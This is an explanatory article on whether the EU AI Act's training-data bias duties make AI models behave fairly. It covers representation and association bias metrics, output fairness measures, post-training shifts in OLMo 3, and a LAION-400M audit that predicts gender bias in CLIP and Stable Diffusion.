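# Do fairness rules for training data make AI models behave fairly?

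## Data bias, model bias and how each is measured

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples. If the examples contain few women, the model may recognize women less reliably. If they show women mostly as nurses, it may draw a man whenever someone asks for a doctor. Researchers use the term data bias for properties of a dataset that can have such effects. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the standards bodies ISO and IEC: data properties that, if unaddressed, "lead to AI systems that perform better or worse ...". The paper uses the term model bias for bias in the outputs of a model trained on such data. An output disparity is a measured difference in what a model produces or decides for different groups.

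Some laws impose data duties, which are legal obligations that concern the dataset and not the model's behavior. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, must examine their datasets for bias and take measures against any they find, as the European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out. *Recital 67*, in the Act's preamble, explains that good data help keep such systems from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination. According to Görge and colleagues, the expectation behind data duties is that training on debiased data yields debiased models, but researchers dispute this.

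The dispute is about fact. Read strictly, the ISO definition makes data bias depend on an effect, which inspecting a dataset cannot establish. A data audit, which measures a dataset without running any model, finds skews, but whether those skews make a system treat people differently depends on what happens afterwards.

### From the corpus to the deployed system

To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a model on a very large collection of text, called the corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Another company may then fine-tune the assistant on a smaller dataset of its own, or just write a prompt for it, and build it into a product.

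Researchers can study the middle of this chain in OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the training data and a copy of the model for each stage. Post-training has three steps: supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, preference optimization on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the base model and the three later versions write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds that the worker was a woman rose at every step, reaching 3.14 times the base model's odds after the last. The supervised data do not explain the first rise, because words for women outnumber words for men by only 7.7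 percent and most mentions of the tested occupations lean male. An audit of the corpus would have described the model's initial bias but missed how it changed during post-training.

The AI Act's dataset requirements apply to training, validation and testing data. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used "for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. On that wording, training data includes the corpus, the post-training examples and a later company's fine-tuning examples, though the later company may not be able to inspect the corpus. Developers use validation data to tune the training process. Rules about what a test set contains make good measurement possible, but they set no limit on the result. The dataset requirements do not mention prompts, which count as "input data",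 a category the Act defines separately. They also do not cover things that are not data, such as the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning or the cut-off below which an employer rejects an applicant.

### Two ways for a dataset to be skewed

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, a study of models that match images with captions, give definitions precise enough to compute. Representation bias concerns how often groups appear:

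representation bias = the largest value, over all groups k, of | target share of k − actual share of k |

If the target is half men and half women, and 80 percent of the images show only men, the representation bias is 0.30. The auditor chooses the target. Görge and colleagues set it at equal shares and calculate bias as half the sum of the gaps between actual and target shares, rather than the largest gap. The two methods give the same result for two groups. For five religions, their target is a fifth each, though they note that English has more Christian than Buddhist vocabulary.

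Association bias concerns what groups appear with:

association bias = the largest value, over all groups k and concepts r, of | share of k's examples that carry r − share of all other examples that carry r |

A dataset can have no representation bias and still have association bias. Suppose a dataset describes 500 men and 500 women, and 90 of its 100 doctors are men. Against a target of equal shares, its representation bias is zero, so it passes any check that only counts men and women. Its association bias is 0.16, because 18 percent of the men (90 of 500) and 2 percent of the women (10 of 500) are doctors. That difference is small only because there are few doctors. With ten doctors, nine of them men, it would be 0.016. An auditor may prefer to measure the share of doctors who are men, which is 90 percent in both cases. A rule that sets a threshold has to specify which measure the threshold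 applies to.

If a model trained on the 1,000 records learns the frequencies exactly and draws its answers at random from them, 90 percent of the doctors it produces are men, matching the data. If it always gives the most likely answer, 100 percent are men. The dataset is the same in both cases, but the second shows bias amplification, an output disparity larger than the corresponding skew in the training data.

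A setting called temperature moves language models between these two behaviors by controlling how strongly they favor likely words. If a model's odds of choosing a man over a woman are 9 to 1, a temperature of T changes them to 9^(1/T) to 1. At T = 1 the model produces 90 percent men, at 0.7 about 96 percent, at 0.5 about 99 percent, and at 0.2 almost only men. A real story settles a character's gender over many words, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but temperature does affect the result. In the OLMo 3 experiment, Gadhia and colleagues used these same four temperatures, and each rise of roughly 0.3 cut the odds of a female character by 29 percent.

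Suppose the developer repairs the dataset until 51 of the 100 doctors are men. The association bias drops to 0.004, which is within any sensible tolerance. The model that copies frequencies now makes 51 percent of its doctors men, but the model that picks the most likely answer still makes all of them men, so no tolerance on the data limits what that second model does.

Real models also generalize, which neither of these toy models does. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every link between pilots and men from a set of captioned images. The model may still connect the two, because cockpits look like machines and the rest of the data associates machines with men. An audit of the data that checks only the link between pilots and men will not detect this.

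### What "representative" can mean

If 90 of 100 doctors in some country really are men, the invented dataset is accurate and, in one common sense of the word, representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed how researchers use the term and found no agreed definition; the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller had counted six usages in 1979. For AI, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard consider the most important distinction to be between a sample that reflects the population, with every group in its true proportion, and a sample that covers it, with every relevant group present in any proportion. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a third meaning, citing Buolamwini and Raji, who ask for equal numbers from each subgroup of a system's users.

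Suppose a face-recognition system will be trained on 1,000 photographs for a town where 95 percent of people belong to group A and 5 percent to group B. Matching population shares requires 950 photographs of group A and 50 of group B, but equal shares require 500 of each, so no dataset can satisfy both. Coverage requires enough photographs of group B for the system to work on people in that group, and that number depends on the system.

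Matching population shares in training data can work against small groups. When training aims for a low average error, the 50 photographs of group B have little influence on the model, since an error rate of 20 percent on that group adds only one percentage point to the total. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* notes that the literature uses "representation bias" for two different complaints. One is that a sample departs from the true proportions, and the other is that it matches them and so leaves small groups with worse performance. A developer who adjusts a sample to match the true proportions can therefore make the model perform worse for small groups.

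Coverage is hard to measure. One formula that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give is the Shannon entropy of the group shares, −Σ s log s, where s is each group's share. It comes to 0.20 for the 950 and 50 photographs and to 0.69, the maximum for two groups, for 500 and 500. But it also comes to 0.69 for five photographs of each group, because it measures how equal the shares are and not whether there are enough photographs to learn from. A developer also can't balance everything at once. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard report that an attempt to balance the people in ImageNet, a standard image collection, could handle only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race with gender left too few pictures.

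The European Commission's published wording is "sufficiently representative", given the system's purpose and the people its provider intends it to be used on. This is closest to coverage of the people the system will be used on, though the wording doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number.

A further difficulty, which better sampling does not solve, is that choosing the reference against which an audit measures a dataset partly means deciding what the outputs ought to look like. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* recounts a dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two thirds of the benefit. The insurers defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Their opponents argued that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that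 equal treatment was a right whatever the figures. The second argument would hold even if the sample were perfect, and it also applies to the doctors.

### Measuring outputs

An output test runs the model or system and compares results between groups. Where a system makes yes-or-no decisions, the simplest quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's members whom the system selects:

selection rate of group g = members of g selected ÷ all members of g

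difference in selection rates = selection rate of a − selection rate of b

impact ratio of g = selection rate of g ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a hiring tool selects 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, the selection rates differ by 10 percentage points and the second group's impact ratio is 0.75. If the rates are 4 and 3 percent, the ratio is the same but the difference is 1 point. When the rates are equal, the tool meets a condition called demographic parity.

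Selection rates say nothing about whether the decisions were right. For that one needs the gap in error rates, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the matching condition, equalized odds: among people who share the same true outcome, the system should say yes equally often in each group. In symbols, with A for the group, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the decision, the gap is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)

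For y = 1, this compares how often qualified people get a yes across groups, and for y = 0, how often unqualified people do. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to qualified people.

Measures based on selection rates can contradict those based on error rates. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, 50 of them qualified in group A and 20 in group B, and the tool selects 30 from each. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the tool selects qualified applicants first, it rejects 20 of the 50 in group A and none in group B, where it also accepts 10 of the 80 unqualified applicants. Qualified applicants are then selected at a rate of 60% in group A and 100% in group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Selection rates are easier to compute because they require only the tool's decisions, whereas error rates also require a record of who was qualified,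 which may itself be biased.

Language models mostly produce text, so researchers have built other tests for them. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs in which a pronoun could refer to either of two professions: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the model has to say who the pronoun refers to. US labor statistics determine which version fits the stereotype.

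stereotype score = accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype − accuracy on sentences that go against it

A model that gets 80 percent of the first kind right and 60 percent of the second scores 20 points. A model that guesses at random scores about zero, so the score is hard to interpret without the two accuracies. Other stereotype benchmarks, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, have flaws that matter when a developer uses them to judge a repaired dataset.

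These numbers are on different scales, so an association bias of 0.16 in a dataset cannot be compared with an impact ratio of 0.75 to see which is worse. A model can be said to amplify bias only if someone has measured the same quantity in both the data and the model's output, as with the share of men among the doctors. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues make this possible for image models by applying their two formulas first to the labels in the data and then to the model's predicted probabilities.

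### Correlation and intervention

One of two ways to connect a dataset with a model's behavior is to measure both and check whether they are correlated. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people in a collection of some 400 million captioned images and calculated how often the images show women for each of many social categories. They then compared these figures with the gender bias of image models trained on that collection or on similar data. A linear fit to the data figures accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias between categories (the R² statistic).

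A model can amplify every skew in its training data and still have a perfect R². Suppose the share of men in a set of occupations runs from 30 to 70 percent in the data, and a model doubles each occupation's distance from an even split, so that 60 percent becomes 70 and 40 becomes 30. R² would be 1. A high R² also doesn't show how much correcting the data would reduce the model's bias. The word "nurse" may lean female in the model partly through "hospital" or "uniform", which lean the same way in the data, and then correcting the pictures of nurses would remove only part of the effect. Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain the models on altered data, and they leave such indirect links to later work. A strong correlation does support a duty to audit the data, because an audit can identify the categories where the model is likely to be biased.

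The duty to correct requires the other kind of evidence, an experiment that changes the data and retrains the model. Nadkarni and colleagues start with a copy of a language model saved partway through training. In the next stretch of training data, they edit or replace the documents they suspect of causing a behavior, then train the copy on that stretch with everything else the same and in the same order. They compare the result with a model trained on the original stretch. They run each version several times because even identical runs on the same data produce slightly different results.

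A causal effect, in their sense, is a measurable change after such an edit. The edited feature need not be the only cause, and the behavior need not disappear. In their work on factual knowledge, they replaced the documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The model did worse on those facts but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentions either half, which meant changing 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the documents instead of 0.5 to 4.7 percent. Results from edits on that scale are also open to doubt, because the edits change the vocabulary and subject matter of the remaining data.

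An experiment of this kind comes close to what a data duty requires of a developer, and it can show how much a given correction changes a given output. If the correction fails, the experiment shows less, because a different correction might have worked. Görge and colleagues point out that some studies compare a model fine-tuned on debiased data with the same model before any fine-tuning, which attributes to debiasing any effect that fine-tuning on the uncorrected data would also have had. A result measured on the base model applies only to that model. To be relevant to the people a deployed system affects, the measurement has to be made after post-training, with the prompts and settings the system uses.

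## The European Union's rules on training data

Recital 67 of the AI Act gives high-quality data a vital role in preventing unlawful discrimination, but it does not treat data as the only source of bias. It says biases can lie in the datasets, especially historical ones, or arise once a system is in use. Biases inherited from the data, it adds, tend to grow and so "perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination". Recital 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, accepts that harmful biases can also result from what the organizations using a system do with it.

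The Act's most specific duties on bias concern datasets, and no provision limits how large a disparity in outputs may be. Those duties can prevent discrimination on their own only if fair data is enough to make a model behave fairly. The rules described above do not include that claim.

### The duties in Article 10

Suppose a company trains software on past hiring decisions in Dutch hospitals to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and now wants to sell it to hospitals in Portugal. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and each hospital that uses the software is a deployer. Article 10 requires the provider to apply data governance practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" to its training, validation and testing data. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) lists the eight subjects these practices must cover, including where the data came from,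 how people labeled and cleaned it, and what the provider assumes the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

That last item is important because the nursing software depends on the assumption that a manager's decision to hire someone measures how suitable the person was. If managers regularly turned down good nurses who had trained abroad, the software will learn to do the same, even if the dataset contains many such nurses. Article 10 requires the provider to formulate the assumption, but it does not expressly require evidence that the assumption holds.

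The provider must then examine the data for possible biases. The duty covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Like the ISO definition of data bias, the duty depends on a bias's likely effects, so a provider examining the dataset needs to know something about the model's outputs. The provider could learn this by training the model and testing its outputs, but the wording does not require that, and a reasoned prediction would probably be enough.

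The provider must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it identifies. The word "appropriate" leaves the method open, so the provider might collect more records, reweight the ones it has, or rewrite text, as Görge and colleagues did in a pipeline designed around the Act. Mitigating a bias does not require removing it entirely, and Article 10 does not state how much may remain. It also does not require the provider to compare a model trained on the corrected data with one trained on the original, which would show whether the measure worked. A separate item requires the provider to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and to work out how to address them.

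Paragraph 3 contains the duty people usually mean when they speak of representative data. Datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. As the sentence is worded, "to the best extent possible" does not apply to representativeness, so a provider that could not find enough records on some group cannot defend itself by saying it did its best. It can still argue that the records it has are sufficient.

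Everything in the paragraph also depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines. If the company declares that its software is not for ranking applicants with foreign diplomas, it has a good argument that its data need not represent them. A provider can therefore make its data fit the purpose by narrowing the purpose, and the excluded applicants are protected only if hospitals respect the restriction.

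The datasets must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, "where applicable", regarding the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider may meet these requirements with one dataset or several combined. Combining datasets makes compliance easier because a later dataset can fill gaps in an earlier one, but shares calculated over the pooled records do not reflect the order in which the model learned from them. In the OLMo 3 experiment, the model's gender bias changed with each stage of post-training, and a pooled count would not have shown this.

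Paragraph 4 requires datasets to take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Dutch records reflect Dutch diplomas and career paths, so a provider selling to Portuguese hospitals would have to account for the differences. Under Article 42 of the Act, a system is presumed to comply with paragraph 4 if its provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting. The presumption does not depend on how the system actually treats Portuguese applicants.

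Fitting the data to its setting can conflict with removing bias. A dataset that reflects hiring in Portuguese hospitals also reflects whatever discrimination occurs there. Paragraph 4 gives the provider a reason to keep that pattern in the data, while paragraph 2 gives it a reason to reduce the pattern where harm is likely. The Act does not rank the two requirements, and for most uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

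### Which systems the duty covers, and from when

Article 10 applies to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing, border control or some forms of biometric identification. A provider can avoid this classification by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment. If a high-risk system is built without training a model, as a set of hand-written rules is, Article 10's duties apply only to its test data.

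The 2026 amendments slightly reduce the reach of Article 10. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to products under one group of product laws, which covers aviation and other sectors; the legislators expect sector rules to incorporate equivalents "in due course". For the other group, which includes medical devices, the European Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 where the product law already gives equal or better protection, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where such limits apply. They must not reduce the overall level of protection, but a medical-device safety rule could be judged equivalent even if it is less specific about bias than Article 10.

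No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation, which postponed both dates, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months. It is too early to say what Article 10 has achieved, and for now the case for it rests on research into data and models.

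A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is not in itself a high-risk system, and its developer mainly has to disclose information. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must describe the origin and curation of the data and, "where applicable", methods for detecting identifiable biases. A developer can meet this documentation requirement without making its data representative or mitigating any biases it finds. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation requirements but must still publish the summary.

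Article 55 also requires providers of the largest models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights across society. This could cover large-scale discrimination, but the duty concerns risks from the model, not the composition of its training data.

If the nursing company builds its software on a language model, only the software is high-risk. The company depends on the model's developer for information about the model's training data, and the amended Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide.

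### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Checking whether a dataset under-represents an ethnic group, or whether a tool rejects its members more often, requires knowing who belongs to the group. EU data protection law normally forbids processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A provider can therefore count men and women under ordinary rules but needs special permission to count Muslims or people with disabilities.

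The original Act gave that permission in Article 10(5), and only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation deleted the paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. The first part of that article lets these providers process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias in line with Article 10. They may do this only if they could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must also secure and pseudonymise the data, keep it from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

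The deletion rule protects the people in the dataset, but it can make it harder to check a retrained model for bias. A provider that corrects a bias, deletes the data and retrains the model a year later may have to gather the same sensitive information again to find out whether the bias has returned.

The second part of Article 4a, which is new, extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. In recital 9, the European Union gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, where bias can keep certain groups from public services. A chatbot developer may now use data on ethnicity, under the same safeguards, to look for bias likely to cause discrimination. Before the change, a company outside the high-risk class could say that privacy law kept it from testing for ethnic bias. That excuse is now much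 weaker, but the company can still choose not to test, because the paragraph "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

Article 4a already applies, unlike Article 10. The legislators arranged this so that providers could start looking for bias before the data duties take effect. It is uncertain how much providers will use the permission. Davenport, who convenes the European working group on both the bias and the dataset standards, reported in 2025 that the group was not standardising the earlier version of the permission. Davenport's reasons included a lack of prior work and the difficulty of standardising a phrase like "strictly necessary".

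### What the Act requires of outputs

The Act's closest equivalent to an output test is its documentation requirement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to include signed test reports and the metrics used to measure accuracy and "potentially discriminatory impacts". The documentation must also give the system's degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. A provider can hardly supply this information without running the system and comparing groups. But the documentation is meant for regulators, the Act specifies no metric, and no result counts as a failure. Small companies may provide the same elements in simplified form, an option that the 2026 amendments extended to somewhat larger firms. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers some of the information in the instructions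 for use, which must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

The accuracy rule itself, Article 15, demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" and a declaration of the metrics. An average can satisfy this while hiding a large gap. If the nursing software judges 900 applicants from one group with 95 percent accuracy and 100 from another with 70 percent, its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent. The group figures in the documentation would expose this case, but equal accuracy does not rule out unequal treatment either. Take two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 qualified people:

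| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |

The software makes ten mistakes in each group, all in the applicants' favor in group A and all against them in group B. The impact ratio is 0.67, but a provider that reported only accuracy by group would report no difference.

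Article 9, on risk management, is broader. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider that lists discrimination as a risk and chooses the impact ratio as its metric will have to test whether the system's outputs differ between groups. But the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold, so it can choose to test only accuracy.

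Article 15 addresses feedback loops by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose 60 percent of the people hired in the first training set are men, and the software raises the odds that a hire is a man by a factor of 1.2. If the provider retrains it on the hires it helped to make, and the odds rise by the same factor each round, men account for 72 percent of hires after three rounds. The rule is the only part of the Act's main requirements that directly addresses biased outputs, and it applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Software that stays fixed between yearly releases may fall outside it, though each new release would need training data that meets Article 10.

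Article 72 obliges the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after sale, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements set no limit on disparity, so the provider will monitor for disparity only if its own risk plan calls for it. The rules on sensitive data make such monitoring harder. A Portuguese hospital may now record applicants' ethnicity to check the software for bias, but Article 4a forbids it to pass those records to the provider. The hospital could presumably send selection rates for whole groups, which identify nobody, but Article 4a doesn't oblige it to calculate them. The provider must report a breach of fundamental-rights law caused by the system as a serious incident, but it can do so only once someone has noticed the disparity.

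Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems. They must forecast who is likely to be affected and what harm might follow, but they need not measure anything. A public hospital would have to do this assessment for the nursing software, but an ordinary private employer using similar software would not. The format is not yet final, since the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft questionnaire.

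Together, these provisions make it hard for a conscientious provider to avoid measuring disparity, but a reluctant provider can fairly easily choose a measure that shows little of it. The Act leaves it to the EU's separate anti-discrimination laws to determine when a disparity is unlawful.

### The draft standards

Legislators left the meaning of words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" largely to technical standards. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The legislators give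 the delay as one reason for postponing Article 10.

Two of the drafts are directly relevant, prEN 18283 on managing bias and prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that experts reviewed both at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, and it covers quality management.

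The bias draft is further along than the dataset draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists an English version of the bias draft dated November 2026. This suggests that the public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote, has begun or is close. In August, the page listed no such version of the dataset draft. A month earlier, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, had recorded both drafts as under development.

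In late October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry on the quality-management standard would open within weeks. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments and fell short of the required approval, and the standard was published in October 2026, roughly a year after the announcement. At that pace, a bias standard entering enquiry now would arrive shortly before December 2027. It could come sooner, because the accelerated procedure lets a standard skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, but any comments would then not be addressed until the next edition.

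Neither draft's public summary mentions a numerical threshold. The dataset draft, as DIN describes it, "defines metrics and methodology" for assessing qualities such as representativeness, and the bias draft defines "concepts, measures and requirements". In the outline that Davenport presented in June 2025, the heading on measures of bias had the note "help welcomed", so the group had not yet settled how to measure bias, let alone what limits to set on it. Drafts are confidential while the committee works on them, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

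The companion draft on risk management gives the best public indication of the approach. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the bias standard does the same, two companies with identical datasets could both comply while choosing different tolerances.

The bias draft covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design as well as bias in datasets. The 2025 outline had separate chapters on reducing bias in data and on reducing the impact of biased data, which allows for correcting a system without first repairing its dataset. But DIN's summary describes this bias as "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", within the context of the Act, which limits the draft's scope. A hospital that wants nurses with no gaps in their careers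 could write that into the specification, and its hiring software would then reject more women because many have taken time off to raise children. Anti-discrimination law may well forbid the result, but whether the standard would treat it as bias depends on how much weight its final text gives the specification relative to the Act.

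## LAION-400M: predicting image-model bias from a data audit

If a provider looks only at its data to judge which skews are likely to cause harm, it assumes that skews in the data predict skews in the trained model's outputs. Girrbach and colleagues tested this assumption on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2021. Developers have used LAION's collections to train CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image, and text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

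### Labeling 200 million people

LAION-400M has no record of who is in the pictures. LAION distributes only captions and links to the images, and some links stop working over time. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy they had collected in September 2022, which holds 90.7 percent of the original image-caption pairs. When Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from its much larger successor, they could retrieve only 46 percent of the images.

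A detection program drew boxes around the people in each image. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. That left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images. In a check of 200 images, a human annotator found that 10 percent had a box around something other than a person and 7.5 percent had a person without a box.

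The researchers trained their own classifier to label so many boxes. Existing models that answer questions about pictures first sorted 3 million boxes into women, men, both and unclear. The researchers then selected 25,000 boxes for each category, and three models had given the same label to 94 percent of the selected boxes. On boxes held back from training, the classifier matched the earlier label 97 percent of the time. These were mostly easy cases, because the selection had removed most of the boxes that models labeled differently. On two public datasets with human labels, the classifier scored 95 and 90 percent.

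Race was harder to label. The researchers used seven categories and began with images whose captions contain a related country name or ethnic term. They kept a box only if the labels from three models all matched the caption. They kept 33.5 percent of the boxes in the search for Black people but only 2.7 percent in the search for Latinos. The classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance fits what the models associate with each group. Two human annotators then labeled 648 images. Agreement on race, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.64 between the classifier and a human and 0.65 between the two humans. The classifier is about as reliable as a person here, but people do not agree very well on race. All the labels describe how someone appears to others, which may differ from how they identify.

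### Group shares and crime words

Men appear in about 42 percent of the boxes and women in 35 percent. Men make up 55 percent of these two groups combined, a representation bias of only 0.05 against a target of equal shares. White people account for about 28 percent of the boxes, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. For more than half of the boxes, the classifier could not assign a race.

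The associations are stronger. Girrbach and colleagues drew up a list of 63 crime-related words and retrieved the images whose captions contain one. For each group they calculated

relative change = (group's share of the images with crime words ÷ group's usual share) − 1

| Group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
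| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The list includes "murderer" and "thief" but also "warrant", "prosecution" and "acquittal", so a photograph of a prosecutor can count as much as one of a defendant. The figures show which groups appear alongside talk of crime, but not whether the captions describe them as criminals. A model that learns from what occurs together may not distinguish between the two.

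### The transfer test

To see whether such associations carry over to models, Girrbach and colleagues turned to gender and to a much longer list of words. They took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from earlier research on image search, and 356 more from a list that also includes many adjectives. Each word occurs in at least 100 captions. For every category they kept the images that show only women or only men and calculated

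share of women in the data = images of women only ÷ (images of women only + images of men only)

CLIP makes no pictures, so its bias needs a different measure. It converts images and words into lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two lists point in the same direction. For a category c, the gender association is

d(c) = (mean similarity of c to images of women − mean similarity of c to images of men) ÷ standard deviation of c's similarity to all these images

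If "nurse" had a mean similarity of 0.24 to the images of women and 0.22 to those of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, its d would be 1. A negative d means the word is more similar to the images of men.

Across the longer list, the share of women in the data correlated with CLIP's gender association at 0.75, 0.80 or 0.84 (R² of 0.57, 0.64 and 0.71), depending on which of three sets of photographs represented women and men. Results were similar for 12 CLIP models.

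For Stable Diffusion, the researchers could count women directly. They used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the category, and aimed for 100 pictures per category that showed exactly one person of recognizable gender. The share of women in these pictures correlated with the share in the data at 0.80 for both versions tested, 1.1 and 1.4 (R² was 0.64 and 0.63, respectively).

### What "60–70 percent" means

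Girrbach and colleagues summarize these R² values by writing that a linear fit predicts 60–70 percent of the models' gender bias. The test did not measure how much of a model's bias comes from its data, though the figure is easy to misread that way.

R² also makes predictions for a single category seem more accurate than they are. The typical prediction error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so at an R² of 0.64 it is still 0.6 times the error of guessing the average for every category. If the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across categories, a prediction from the data would typically miss by 18 points. That is accurate enough to choose which of 2,000 categories to test first, but much too rough to replace the output test for "surgeon".

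Part of the unexplained variation is probably noise. A share estimated from 100 pictures has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and a category with 100 captions may have far fewer usable images in the data. Another part of the variation may come from indirect links, like the one between "nurse" and "hospital", which the count leaves out.

Girrbach and colleagues think the relationship is S-shaped for Stable Diffusion, with the model pushing gender shares toward the extremes, although a cubic curve raised R² by only one to three points over a straight line. Many categories whose training images show mostly women still produced mostly pictures of men. In those cases an audit predicts the wrong direction of bias. A developer who relied on it might remove images of women to balance the category, making the outputs even more male.

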